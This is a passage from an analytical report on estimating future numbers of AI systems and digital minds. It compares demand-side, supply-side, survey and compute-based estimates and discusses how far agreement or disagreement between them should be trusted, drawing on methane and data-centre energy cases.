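Epoch AI's comparison covers the next few years, and demand can't keep growing tenfold a year for long. At that rate, it would rise from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second to 100 tokens a second for every person on Earth in only two to four years. After that, demand would have to grow more slowly or come from systems whose number doesn't depend on the number of people, such as virtual researchers. Supply growth will slow as well, but a shortage in 2027 is weak evidence of one in 2050.

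Epoch AI also counts all uses of large models, while Shiller's claim is about digital minds. His median estimate is that 4.82 million of these systems will exist in 2030. If people used them like virtual friends, about 170,000 would be running at an average moment. The chips in Epoch AI's calculation could already run about 5 million at once at the end of 2025, even with the longest inputs. Digital minds would use only about 3% of that capacity, so a general shortage would affect them mainly through competition with other users.

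That competition could be severe. At Kimi K2.6's price of $4 per million output tokens, an hour of activity at 100 tokens a second costs $1.44. A virtual friend used for 6 hours a week would cost about $450 a year, not counting input tokens, which is far from virtually free. If prices rose tenfold, most people couldn't afford one. Programmers can justify such prices more easily because their work earns money. By 2050, though, computing per dollar improves 16-fold in Shiller's moderate scenario, which would reduce the cost to about $28 a year for the same model.

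Services could also switch to smaller models. Epoch AI expects everyday users to use smaller models when computing is scarce, while the largest models go to the most productive work. Switching to a model that needs a tenth of the computing per token would make up for a tenfold shortage without reducing the number of AI friends. But the friends would be less capable, and fewer of them might show enough of Shiller's traits to count as digital minds.

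Shiller's claim therefore holds up fairly well for the common social uses in 2050, and less well for the next few years. It is weakest for researchers and simulated people, whose numbers could grow until they used all the available computing. He allows for this when he says scarcity might restrain the more indulgent uses. But he also suggests that the world may soon have more computing than it can use, and Epoch AI's figures are evidence against that for now.

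### Working back to chips and electricity

Forecasters can check any deployment scenario by turning the supply calculation round:

chips = N × c ÷ (u × R)

Here N is the number of concurrent systems, c is the compute per system, R is the peak rate of one chip and u is the fraction of that peak the chip achieves in practice. Multiplying the number of chips by the power each one draws gives the total electrical power.

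Take the median demand of 48 million concurrent systems, each needing 3.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Shiller rates Nvidia's B200 chip at 2.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in a 32-bit format and 1,000 watts. If chips achieve 10% of their peak, the systems need

48 million × 3.7 × 10¹³ ÷ (0.1 × 2.2 × 10¹⁵) = about 8 million chips,

which would draw about 8 gigawatts. The world generates around 30,000 terawatt-hours a year, or 3,400 gigawatts on average. The next table compares this with two larger scenarios, all using present-day chips and leaving out the power for cooling.

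| Scenario | Concurrent systems | B200 chips | Power | Share of world electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median demand, 2050 | 48 million | 8 million | 8 GW | 0.2% |
| 97.5th percentile of demand, 2050 | 3.3 billion | 550 million | 550 GW | 16% |
| One always-on system per person | 8 billion | 1.4 billion | 1,400 GW | 40% |

Shiller estimates the world's 2025 chip production at about 5 million chips. At that rate, meeting median demand would take a little over a year and a half of production. Meeting the 97.5th percentile would take more than a century, so it depends on the industry continuing to expand. Power is less of an obstacle if efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year. Ten years of that improvement would cut electricity use by a factor of 29, bringing the 97.5th percentile down to about 19 gigawatts.

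These figures are averages over the day. If everyone used their AI friend in the same four evening hours, the median scenario would need about 49 million chips instead of 8 million. Total daily electricity use would be about the same if idle chips drew little power.

The check is most useful for very large forecasts, such as the one by Refai-Ahmed and colleagues of about 4.1 trillion agents in 2036. If each agent ran for 6 hours a week on a model as small as Llama-2 7B, together they would draw about 930 gigawatts with present-day chips and about 32 after ten years of efficiency gains, which is possible. But if each agent needed the 3.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s of the running example, the total would still be about 860 gigawatts after those gains, a quarter of the world's present electricity. Trillions of agents are therefore plausible by 2036 only if most of them are very small programs or are idle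 nearly all the time.

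## How much agreement between the estimates proves

Shiller calls his two approaches independent. His headline figures for 2050 are 1.34 billion digital minds from the demand side and 2.32 billion from the supply side, which differ by less than a factor of two. Readers may well trust each figure more because the other is close to it. How much more they should trust it depends on whether one estimate could have been wrong without the other being wrong too, and on how easily the two could have been this close by chance.

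### Why agreement can be evidence

Suppose two researchers want to know how many AI tutors the invented town has. One surveys the residents, and the other counts the accounts in the tutoring company's records. Residents may exaggerate, and the records may include accounts that nobody uses, but these errors are unrelated. If both researchers get about 30,000, the true number is unlikely to be 5,000, because the two errors would have had to be about the same size by coincidence.

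Philosophers of science call a result robust if several different methods lead to it. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), Wimsatt traces the idea to Aristotle and describes scientists using several methods to "triangulate" on one phenomenon. Kuorikoski and Marchionni argue in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena* that triangulation is valuable because it controls for each method's likely errors and biases.

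Two estimates can share an error even when they come from separate surveys. Suppose one researcher surveys the town by phone and another by post. Both find that 20% of adults have a tutor and that those adults have 1.5 tutors each on average, and both multiply by the 100,000 adults on the town's register. If the register is out of date and only 60,000 adults live there, both researchers will report 30,000 tutors when the town has 18,000.

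The biologist Richard Levins made a related argument about mathematical models in 1966. Every model contains false simplifications, so he recommended building several that share one biological assumption but make different simplifications. If they all gave similar results, the results probably didn't depend on the simplifications. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies," he wrote. The philosopher Margherita Harris describes this line as a shibboleth for supporters of the method and questions what it means.

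*Derivational Robustness and Independence* explains that a result found in every model can still be false if all the models share a false component. Lehtinen argues in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that agreement among models confirms something about the world only if something also connects the models' results to empirical evidence.

Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, warns that arguments from robustness can lead to incorrect conclusions. He has also called robustness "worse than useless" where different kinds of evidence conflict. Hey (2015), in *Robust and Discordant Evidence*, defends robustness against this charge as a goal for researchers. For population forecasts, Stegenga's warning matters most when a forecaster can choose from many possible estimates, since some of them will probably agree.

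Agreement between two estimates is therefore good evidence only under three conditions:

1. The estimates use separate inputs.
2. Their likely errors are separate too. One person's optimism can affect two inputs that look unrelated.
3. They had a real chance of disagreeing.

### Putting a number on it

Bayes' rule shows how much the third condition matters. Let d be the difference between the base-10 logarithms of the two estimates, so d = 0 means exact agreement and d = 1 means a tenfold gap. If both methods are sound, meaning their errors are no larger than their stated log spreads suggest, d is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ. If one method is badly wrong, its extra error, with standard deviation τ, raises the standard deviation of d to √(σ² + τ²).

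The peak of a normal distribution is lower the wider the distribution is. Exact agreement is therefore more likely if both methods are sound, and it multiplies the odds of soundness by

√(σ² + τ²) ÷ σ.

In the running example, the demand estimate has a log spread of 0.94 and the supply estimate 1.70, so σ = √(0.94² + 1.70²) = 1.94. If τ = 3, meaning that a bad error is typically a factor of a thousand, the multiplier is 1.8. Someone who began with a 50% chance that both methods were sound should raise it to 65%.

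Now suppose each estimate were uncertain by a factor of only about 1.4 (σ = 0.2). The multiplier would be 15, and the same person should go from 50% to 94%.

| | Wide estimates (σ = 1.94) | Narrow estimates (σ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier for exact agreement | 1.8 | 15 |
| Chance of agreeing within a factor of three if both are sound | 19% | 98% |
| The same chance if one is badly wrong | 11% | 13% |
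| Gap beyond which the comparison counts against soundness | 360 times | 3 times |

Wide estimates usually miss each other even when both methods are sound, so a match is mostly luck in either case. The last row comes from the formula for inexact agreement, which multiplies the result above by

exp[−(d² ÷ 2) × (1 ÷ σ² − 1 ÷ (σ² + τ²))].

In the running example, the median estimates are 48 million concurrent systems for demand and 870 million for supply. This 18-fold gap lowers the multiplier only from 1.8 to 1.6. Even a 300-fold gap would count very slightly in favour of both methods, so the comparison is a weak test of them.

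Choosing τ requires judgement. The multiplier for exact agreement is 1.1 with τ = 1 and 5.3 with τ = 10, but few forecasters would expect errors of ten orders of magnitude.

All these multipliers apply only if the errors in the two estimates are independent. A mistake that raises both estimates tenfold leaves d unchanged, so agreement provides no evidence about it and the multiplier is 1. The multiplier is also 1 if a forecaster keeps adjusting one estimate until it matches the other, because the two will then agree whether or not they are sound.

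### Shiller's two estimates

Shiller's supply-side results for 2050 cover the 50 combinations of five growth scenarios, five compute shares and two benchmarks for the computing one mind needs (the human brain and Llama-2 7B). They range from about 1,000 minds to 2.2 × 10¹⁴, and the headline figure of 2.32 billion is one of them.

Seven of the 50 cells in the grid lie within a factor of three of the demand median, but the grid would have matched many other medians almost as well. If the median had been 10 million, 100 million or 100 billion, five cells would have been that close, and if it had been 10 billion, six would have been.

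Nothing suggests that Shiller picked the headline cell because it matched median demand. It uses the middle growth scenario and a compute share of 0.01%, the middle of the range he finds most plausible. His benchmark, Llama-2 7B, is a less central choice because it needs the least computing of all the systems he considers. If the benchmark were the human brain, the same cell would hold 3.25 million minds, about 1/400 of median demand. The figure in his "optimistic" column, which he prints beside the headline figure, is about 200 times median demand.

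The two headline series also agree within a factor of three in 2035, 2040 and 2045. These years don't count as three more confirmations, because each series comes from a single set of inputs. Both series also slow down for reasons built into the models, as products reach their adoption ceilings on the demand side and chip production levels off on the supply side.

The match for 2050 also compares the number of existing systems with the number running at the same time. If people use all the systems like virtual friends, converting both estimates to the same unit makes supply 48 times demand instead of 1.7 times. Under the formula above, that would reduce the multiplier from 1.8 to 1.4. Neither the original match nor the corrected gap is much evidence for or against the methods.

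The compute share causes a more serious problem, because it is partly a guess about demand and can move the supply-side estimate by four orders of magnitude. If Shiller overestimated public demand for person-like AI by a factor of ten, his adoption figures would be ten times too high, and his compute share might be too. In that case, the two totals would agree as closely as before, but both would be too high.

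He also chose every input on both sides himself, and acknowledges that they reflect his "biases and misconceptions". Someone who finds a trillion digital minds absurd may unintentionally choose cautious values in both models. In a better test, one person would set the compute share before seeing the demand-side result, or two teams would work without contact.

Shiller warns against reading the convergence as a confident prediction because he had to make many speculative assumptions about technology, markets and social acceptance. He says the approaches converge on a range from millions to tens of billions, which is also too wide for their agreement to mean much. On the supply side, the moderate scenario alone produces roughly that range when the compute share is 0.01% or 0.1% and the benchmark is either the brain or Llama-2 7B.

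His conclusion that the world will probably have enough computing for the digital minds people want is much better supported, because it requires only that supply be at least as large as demand. Of the 50 cells, 24 reach the demand median of 1.34 billion even without converting units. If all of those systems are used like virtual friends, the median is equivalent to 48 million concurrent systems, which 32 cells reach. Many of the remaining cells fall short only because they assume a very small compute share, which operators could raise. At a share of 10%, nine of the ten cells reach 48 million.

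This is robustness in Levins's sense, so the shared assumptions need checking. Every cell measures capacity in FLOP/s, but Epoch AI's work on token supply suggests that systems with very long inputs could need 40 times as much hardware as those with short ones. If every system needed 40 times as much, eight of the ten cells would still be high enough. If the systems also ran continuously, instead of for 6 hours a week, only five would be. The conclusion therefore holds under many assumptions, but not for always-on systems with very long inputs.

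### Three routes to one number of digital employees

A second case shows how several calculations can agree because they contain the same assumption. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a 2026 essay on a personal website, estimates how many AI agents could work a 40-hour week. Its author assumes that each produces 100 tokens a second for 160 hours a month, or 57.6 million tokens, and then reaches the worldwide total by three routes:

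| Route | Calculation | Digital employees |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | AI providers' revenue of $90 billion a year ÷ the yearly cost of one employee's tokens | About 8 million |
| Chips | 3.6 million GPUs ÷ 8 per server × 15 employees per server | 6.8 million |
| Electricity | 10 gigawatts ÷ 650 watts per employee | 15.4 million |

The author presents this agreement as cross-validation and concludes that the number of chips is currently the limit. The highest result is only 2.3 times the lowest, which looks impressively close for such an uncertain quantity.

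However, the first two routes both divide by the assumed output of 100 tokens a second. That assumption sets the cost of an employee, which is $864 a month at $15 per million tokens, and the number of employees per server, which is 15 because a server produces 1,500 tokens a second in normal use. The essay doesn't show where its figure of 650 watts per employee comes from, but 15 employees would draw 9.75 kilowatts. Eight chips at 700 watts each would use 5.6 kilowatts, and the rest of the server and its cooling could plausibly use the remainder. The electricity route therefore probably also assumes 15 employees per server.

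If a useful employee actually needed 1,000 tokens a second, the three results would fall to about 0.8, 0.68 and 1.54 million, but they would agree just as closely. Their agreement therefore cannot test a divisor they all share, and this one is very uncertain. The essay's figure comes to 2.9 million tokens in an eight-hour day, while Epoch AI's comparison with software tasks gave 0.8 to 8 million and its comparison with human thought gave 240,000.

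Without the divisor, the two routes can be compared in tokens per second. At $15 per million tokens, $90 billion a year buys an average of about 190 million tokens a second, while the servers in the chip route could produce about 675 million. These figures come from different evidence, so it is somewhat reassuring that they differ by a factor of only 3.5. But they don't show how many tokens are equivalent to one employee.

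This gap is wider than the one between 8 and 6.8 million because the revenue route counts employees who each work a 160-hour month, while the chip route counts employees running at the same moment. A server that ran all week could run about four sets of 40-hour employees in turn. If their shifts were spread evenly, 6.8 million running at once would mean about 29 million employees.

The revenue estimate also depends on which model's price the author uses. Claude Opus 4.6, at $25 per million tokens, gives 5.2 million employees, while DeepSeek V3.2, a cheap open model, gives 310 million. The author rejects DeepSeek V3.2 as not capable enough for the work. That may be right, but the close agreement depends on this choice, much as Shiller's depends on the compute share.

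Two estimates can also give similar numbers and still disagree, if they cover different things. The chip route gives 6.8 million and Epoch AI gives 7 million digital workers, but Epoch AI's number covers only one company. Scaled up to the world's chips, it is about 100 million, which is 15 times the chip route's figure, or 3.5 times after allowing for shifts.

Agreement about 2026 can't support the essay's forecast of 72 billion digital employees by 2035 either, because the forecast depends on how fast chips and models improve, which none of the three routes tests. In the essay's table, the number of chips grows 60-fold and model efficiency grows 52-fold, which would turn 6.8 million employees into about 21 billion, not 72 billion.

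### Whether an expert survey adds an independent line

The survey by Caviola and Saad seems to offer a third view of Shiller's population. They asked 67 experts to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. Under that assumption, they asked how long it would then take for all digital minds together to match the welfare capacity of various numbers of humans. Welfare capacity is the capacity to benefit or be harmed in a morally significant way.

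| Collective welfare capacity equal to that of | Median time after the first digital mind |
|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 year |
| 1 million humans | 2 years |
| 1 billion humans | 5 years |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 years |

The survey's figure of a billion within five years and Shiller's "billions by 2050" are estimates of different quantities. The survey's digital minds must be capable of subjective experience and have at least roughly the welfare capacity of a human, while Shiller's need only show certain observable traits. Total welfare capacity also doesn't determine the number of individuals, since one system might have a thousand times the capacity of another.

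The survey can support very different figures for 2050, depending on how it is read. If the first digital mind appears in 2040, the medians imply a trillion humans' worth of welfare capacity by 2050, about 750 times Shiller's median count. But the median respondent gave only a 50% chance that anyone would create a digital mind by 2050, so a population of zero would be about as likely as a population above zero. A forecaster who cited the billion figure as confirmation would again be selecting one estimate from a grid of possible ones.

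The growth forecasts don't match well either. Shiller's median demand rises about 50-fold between 2030 and 2035. The survey's medians rise a million-fold in four years, from the equivalent of 1,000 humans to the equivalent of a billion. Respondents pointed out that once a digital mind existed, the computing power used for training could be shifted to running copies. Shiller's adoption model doesn't include this shift, so the survey gives more reason to question his growth rates than to trust his total.

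The survey respondents weren't fully independent of Shiller's work or its inputs. Some of their reasoning used 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a human brain, one of Shiller's benchmarks, and growth rates from Epoch AI, which he also draws on. Most reported some connection to communities that take digital minds seriously, such as effective altruism and LessWrong. Caviola and Saad note that such communities may be echo chambers, though their members may also have changed their minds for good reasons. Shiller commented on the survey while Caviola and Saad were developing it, and they commented on his report.

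The respondents could still be right, and they answered in February and March 2025, months before his report came out. However, 67 people who have read many of the same arguments don't provide 67 separate measurements. The survey gives some independent evidence that informed people find very rapid growth plausible, but almost none that the number in 2050 will be near 1.34 billion.

### An independence audit

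Forecasters can look for shared assumptions by listing every input and marking which estimates use it, preferably before they calculate anything. Comparing two estimates can't test an input that affects both in the same way, but it can reveal a large error in an input that only one of them uses, if the estimates are narrow enough.

The audit should include judgements as well as data. In the table below, the public's appetite for person-like AI appears under Shiller's supply side because it affects the compute share, even though it isn't a term in the formula. "Some" means that at least one survey respondent used the input in their reasoning.

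| Input | Shiller's demand side | Shiller's supply side | Revenue route | Chip route | Electricity route | Expert survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential users and adoption rates | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Appetite for person-like AI | Yes | Yes, through the compute share | – | – | – | Some |
| Shiller's definition of a digital mind | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | No, requires subjective experience |
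| Number of AI chips | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Growth in computing | – | Yes | – | – | – | Some |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a human brain | – | Yes, in half the grid | – | – | – | Some |
| 100 tokens a second per system | – | Yes, in the other half | Yes | Yes | Probably | – |
| 160-hour working month | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Revenue and token prices | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Power available for AI | – | – | – | – | Yes | – |
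| Who chose the inputs | Shiller | Shiller | Essay's author | Essay's author | Essay's author | 67 respondents |

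## Finding the cause of a disagreement

Two estimates of an AI population will almost never match exactly, so a forecaster first has to decide whether the gap is large enough to need explaining. The test compares the gap with the gaps that the stated uncertainties would produce by chance:

z = d ÷ √(σ₁² + σ₂²).

Here d is the difference between the base-10 logarithms of the two medians, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the log spreads. If both estimates are sound and their errors are independent, z falls between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time.

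In the running example, the supply median is 18 times the demand median. The logarithm of 18 is 1.26 and the combined log spread is 1.94, so z is 0.65. Two sound estimates this uncertain would differ by a factor of at least 18 about half the time, so the gap needs no explanation. If each estimate had a log spread of only 0.2, the combined spread would be 0.28 and z would be 4.4. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in 100,000 comparisons, so at least one estimate would almost certainly contain a mistake.

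In the running example, z would reach 2 only if the estimates were about 7,700 times apart. The 360-fold threshold in the previous section was lower because it came from comparing soundness with one alternative, a typical error of a factor of a thousand. Shared inputs pull the two estimates together, which makes the test slightly stricter. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, z rises from 0.65 to 0.85.

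The test applies only to two estimates of the same number. Comparing median demand with the 10% ceiling gives a z of 2.0, but that gap needs no explanation, because the ceiling is an upper limit, not a prediction.

A small z doesn't show that the estimates are free of mistakes either. In the running example, the two medians differed by a factor of only 1.5 before they were converted to a common unit, and by a factor of 18 afterward. Forecasters should therefore check units and scope whatever the value of z.

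### What to check, and in what order

1. Units and dates. Existing systems and concurrent systems can differ by a factor of 28 if people use them like virtual friends. Dates matter most for supply: while chip capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, figures taken a year apart differ by that much.
2. Scope. One estimate may cover a single company or country and the other the world. Hardware has a scope too. Shiller counts chips of the kind built for data centres, and notes that this probably underestimates capacity if most digital minds run on people's own devices.
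3. A missing category. This is mainly a weakness of the demand side, which lists uses one by one. Shiller's adoption model has no place for AI systems that copy themselves, for example.
4. A shared factor with two values. Both estimates may depend on how many hours a system runs or how many tokens it needs, and use different numbers.
5. A real market gap. There may be a shortage, which shows up in prices and rationing, or idle capacity.
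6. A wrong model. Perhaps memory limits the chips and FLOP/s is the wrong measure, or a model designed for consumer products can't describe virtual researchers.

The checks are ordered from least to most work. Idle capacity and a bad model come last because either can explain a gap of any size. A forecaster who starts with them will probably stop looking before finding a simple error in the units.

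### Splitting a gap into factors

When two estimates are products of the same factors, the logarithm of their ratio is the sum of the logarithms of the factor-by-factor ratios:

log(A ÷ B) = log(a₁ ÷ b₁) + log(a₂ ÷ b₂) + …

Each term shows how much of the gap one factor contributes. For example, earlier sections gave two counts of digital workers. The essay *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* gets 6.8 million from its count of chips, while Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI, scaled up to the world's chips, is about 100 million. We can write both as the number of chips, times the share of them serving users, times the tokens each chip produces, divided by the tokens a worker needs, with a last factor for workers taking turns on the same hardware.

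| Factor | Essay | Epoch AI, scaled up | Effect on the ratio | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips running | 3.6 million | 16 million | × 4.44 | +0.648 |
| Share serving users | 100% | 44% | × 0.44 | −0.360 |
| Tokens a second per serving chip | 188 | 458 | × 2.44 | +0.388 |
| Tokens per hour of work | 360,000 | 340,000 | × 1.06 | +0.026 |
| Workers taking turns each day | 1 | 3 | × 3 | +0.477 |
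| Digital workers | 6.8 million | about 100 million | × 15 | +1.18 |

The last factor is the difference in shifts from the previous section, and removing it leaves a fivefold gap. (The previous section got 3.5 by giving the essay's employees weekends off, which Epoch AI's workers don't have.)

The number of chips accounts for most of the rest, so the next step is to find out which chips each source counted. If the essay's chips are newer than the H100, each counts as more than one of Epoch AI's H100-equivalents, and some of the difference in chip numbers is really a difference in tokens per chip. The table also shows two disagreements that nearly cancel, so comparing only the average output of all chips would miss both. The essay assumes that every chip serves users, which raises its estimate, but it gets far fewer tokens from each one, which lowers it.

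A demand-side and a supply-side estimate share few factors, so this method rarely works on them directly. A forecaster can instead ask what value of a single supply input would reproduce the demand figure. In the running example, any one of these changes would close the whole 18-fold gap:

- a compute share of 0.0055% instead of 0.1%;
- world capacity of 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s instead of 3.25 × 10²⁵, slightly below Shiller's "rather conservative" scenario;
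- compute per system of 6.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s instead of 3.7 × 10¹³, about two thirds of the human-brain benchmark.

All three values lie inside the 95% ranges that the example uses. Demand could also meet supply if the average system ran 65% of the time instead of 3.6%. So many plausible changes would close the gap that we can't use it to identify which input is wrong, if any is.

### Methane from US oil and gas

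Climate scientists had a similar problem with smaller numbers. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes an inventory of methane emissions from the country's oil and gas industry. Such inventories multiply the emissions per device by the number of devices. Other researchers flew aircraft around gas fields, measured the methane in the air and inferred each field's emissions. Their estimates were usually higher.

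*Methane Leaks from North American Natural Gas Systems* (Brandt, Heath and colleagues, 2014) reviewed more than 200 studies and showed that the gap was general. According to *Closing the methane gap in US oil and natural gas production*, the review found that national estimates from large field studies were about 1.5 times the EPA's figure.

The following year, in *Reconciling divergent estimates of oil and gas methane emissions*, Zavala-Araiza, Lyon and colleagues closed the gap for one region, the Barnett Shale in Texas, by improving both methods. For the aircraft estimate, they used seven flights instead of the one or two in earlier studies. They also measured ethane, which natural gas contains but landfills and cattle don't emit, to separate the industry's methane from methane from other sources.

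For the ground estimate, the researchers compiled a fuller list of facilities, because past inventories had left out many major sources. A systematic sample of sites includes few of the rare sites that emit a great deal, so two teams also drove around the region looking for plumes. The researchers used a statistical model to correct for this method's bias towards large emitters. The aircraft and ground estimates of total methane then both came to 71 tonnes an hour. For methane from fossil sources, the aircraft estimate was 56 tonnes an hour and the ground estimate was 51, a difference well within the uncertainties. At any given time, 2% of the facilities produced half of the emissions. The new estimate for the industry was 1.9 times the one based on the EPA's inventory.

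Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues (2018) extended the work to the whole country in *Assessment of Methane Emissions from the U.S. Oil and Gas Supply Chain*. They measured whole facilities instead of single components and estimated emissions of 13 million tonnes for 2015, against 8.1 million in the EPA's inventory. Converting the two published 95% intervals to log spreads gives about 0.03 and 0.05, so z is about 3.6. Although this 1.6-fold gap is small compared with the gaps between AI forecasts, it needed an explanation far more than the 18-fold gap in the running example does.

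Alvarez and colleagues found the cause partly by elimination. They rebuilt the inventory with recent component measurements, and its total for gas and oil production came within about 10% of the EPA's, so outdated values weren't the problem. A suspected instrument fault couldn't explain the twofold difference in that part of the industry, which made up about four fifths of the whole gap. That left abnormal operation, such as a tank venting through an open hatch. In an infrared survey of about 8,000 production sites, roughly 4% had large visible plumes, and 90% of those plumes came from tank hatches and vents. Leaking equipment and pneumatic controllers, the EPA's two largest categories, never appeared in the survey.

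Timing also mattered in at least one place. Vaughn, Bell and colleagues (2018), in *Temporal variability largely explains top-down/bottom-up difference in methane emission estimates*, studied a gas field where workers sometimes vent wells by hand to clear liquid from them. They do this at few well pads at any one time, but it made the field's emissions vary by a factor of two. Emissions peaked in mid-afternoon, when aircraft take measurements because the air is well mixed. The related conference paper *Comparing Top-down and Bottom-up Methane Emission Estimates* (2018) reports that in the Fayetteville Shale the two methods agreed during the flights and disagreed at other hours.

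Alvarez and colleagues thought daytime sampling was unlikely to have biased the aircraft estimates nationally. Their facility-based figures differed from the aircraft figures by only 11% on average across nine regions, which leaves little for timing to explain. The two findings are compatible if hand venting is unusually important in some fields. Rare large emitters then explain most of the national gap, while timing explains much of the gap in certain places. Season may matter too, since *An Unexpected Seasonal Cycle in U.S. Oil and Gas Methane Emissions* finds higher emissions in winter.

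The official estimate remained well below the observation-based one even after the cause was found. *Observation-derived 2010-2019 trends in methane emissions and intensities* puts average US methane emissions from 2010 to 2019 at 14.8 million tonnes a year, 70% above the EPA's estimate.

A demand-side count of AI systems that multiplies users by systems per user has the same weakness as the inventory. Suppose that 2% of a company's customers run half of all its agents. A survey of 50 customers then has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including none of these heavy users, and if it includes none, its estimate will be about half the true total. Seeking out the largest users and then correcting for having over-sampled them, as the teams in Texas did, would be more efficient than surveying more ordinary customers. Any count made at the evening peak also has the timing problem.

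### Electricity for data centres

A second dispute is closer to the AI case because it concerned a forecast. Quartz describes a widely cited 2017 projection that data centres could account for more than a fifth of the world's energy use by 2030. Forecasters had good reason to expect fast growth. AGCI's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020) reports that the number of compute instances on the world's servers, a measure of the applications they host, rose more than sixfold between 2010 and 2018. Nobody compiles official figures for data centres' electricity use worldwide, so forecasters had to model it.

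Masanet (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, used detailed figures on equipment and its efficiency instead of extrapolating from the demand for data. The results, as Data Center Knowledge reported them, were that data centres used 205 terawatt-hours in 2018, only 6% more than in 2010, and about 1% of the world's electricity in both years. Written as a sum of logarithms, the change is

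+0.78 (instances) − 0.75 (electricity per instance) = +0.03.

Electricity per instance fell by a factor of about 5.7, equivalent to an efficiency gain of 24% a year, partly because companies moved work from old, inefficient server rooms to large cloud data centres. Someone who had correctly predicted the growth in instances but assumed that electricity per instance would stay at its 2010 level would have predicted about 1,160 terawatt-hours for 2018, nearly six times Masanet's figure.

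*How much energy do data centers use?* compares Masanet's estimate of the level with one from a rival model by Hintemann. For 2020, Masanet's figure is 196 terawatt-hours and Hintemann's is 400. The page's author, who had helped review 258 published estimates, regarded these two research groups as the only credible sources of global models. The best estimates therefore differed by a factor of about two, even though the data centers already existed and meters could in principle have measured their electricity use.

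The flat trend did not last. Masanet's team had warned against complacency, according to the Bren School's *Researchers have developed the most detailed model to date*. By the end of 2025, Epoch AI's sales data implied that AI chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts. Running all year at that power, they would use about 88 terawatt-hours, more than two fifths of what all the world's data centres used in 2018. This estimate is based on chip sales rather than metered use, and chips draw less when idle. But it is hard to doubt that their power use is rising. If computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improves by 40% a year, the power that AI chips need grows about 1.8-fold a year. A forecaster who extended the plateau of the 2010s into the 2020s would have underestimated energy use, the opposite of the mistake in the 2017 projection.

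Compute per system plays the same part in an AI forecast as electricity per instance did here. If efficiency gains of 24% a year reduced it from 2026 to 2050, the same chips could run about 180 times as many systems. It could also rise if operators chose larger models. Forecasters should use separate growth rates for the number of systems and the compute each one needs, and be suspicious of any forecast in which only one of them changes.

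Both cases are limited as guides because no one can collect data on the AI population of 2050. Researchers could return to Texas with more aircraft, and analysts could examine the servers that companies had installed. The nearest substitute is to make both estimates for the current year, find out why they differ, and apply the correction to the 2050 estimates. This can expose a missing category or a wrong usage figure, but it can't test the growth rates between now and 2050. AI systems also have no agreed unit, unlike methane, which is measured in tonnes.

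### When no cause turns up

Sometimes z is large and no check reveals a problem. Measurement specialists call the unexplained extra scatter "dark uncertainty" and commonly allow for it in one of two ways.

The older one comes from the physicist Raymond Birge, who proposed multiplying every stated uncertainty by the same factor until the results are consistent. The factor is the Birge ratio:

R = √[Σ wⱼ(xⱼ − x̄)² ÷ (n − 1)],

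where the xⱼ are the n results, each weight wⱼ is 1 ÷ σⱼ², and x̄ is the weighted average. *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (2019) gives a ratio of 3.6 for 16 measurements of the strength of gravity. With only two estimates, the formula reduces to the size of z, so the discrepancy test also gives the amount of widening. A ratio below 1 calls for none.

The alternative is to add an extra variance, τ², to each estimate. If the errors are independent, the variance of the gap becomes σ₁² + σ₂² + 2τ². Setting this equal to the observed d² gives

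τ² = (d² − σ₁² − σ₂²) ÷ 2,

or zero if the result is negative. The table applies both methods to an 18-fold gap.

| Stated log spreads | Birge ratio | Spreads after multiplying | τ | Spreads after adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 4.4 | 0.89 and 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.89 and 0.89 |
| 0.1 and 0.4 | 3.1 | 0.31 and 1.22 | 0.84 | 0.85 and 0.93 |
| 0.94 and 1.70 (running example) | 0.65 | Unchanged | 0 | Unchanged |

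The methods agree when the two spreads are equal and differ sharply otherwise. Multiplying assumes both forecasters understated their uncertainty by the same proportion, so the more precise estimate keeps its extra weight. Adding assumes an unknown error of similar size affects both estimates, which removes most of that extra weight.

For AI populations, the additive model is usually the safer choice. *A simple tool for weighted averaging of inconsistent data sets* (2024) considers a common multiplier poorly suited to results from different laboratories, because their hidden errors may be very different. A demand model and a chip model have even less in common. *Bayesian model selection* (2021) reports a numerical study in which the additive model estimated the average well even when the multiplicative model was true, but the multiplicative model could be unreliable when the additive model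 was true.

Neither method is much use with only two estimates. Two estimates give only one gap, and a 95% interval for the standard deviation of such gaps runs from about 0.45 to 32 times the observed gap. A Bayesian version of Birge's method multiplies the ratio by √[(n − 1) ÷ (n − 3)], which has no usable value for fewer than four results. Errors common to both estimates don't appear in the gap, and for this reason *Titanic overconfidence* (2026), a study of measurement in chip manufacturing, treats its figure for dark uncertainty as a lower bound. According to *Atomic clock frequency ratios with fractional uncertainty ≤ 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁸* (2025), such methods also assume that the extra variability affects every measurement equally.

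Widening both estimates also treats them as equally at fault, when most of the error may be in one. Someone who had done this with the methane figures in 2018 would have centred the answer near 10 million tonnes, the midpoint of 8.1 and 13 on a logarithmic scale. The evidence pointed to a fault in the inventory, and the later estimate of 14.8 million was even further from that midpoint than 13 million.

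The other option is to report the two estimates separately, each with its own range, and state that the gap is unexplained. This assumes less about the errors, but it leaves readers without a single number, and some will take the one they prefer. Separate reporting is better when a forecaster suspects that one estimate is badly wrong but can't tell which, or that the two describe different populations. Adding τ² is reasonable if both estimates probably describe the same population and the only problem is that each left out some ordinary uncertainty.

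## Pooling the two estimates statistically

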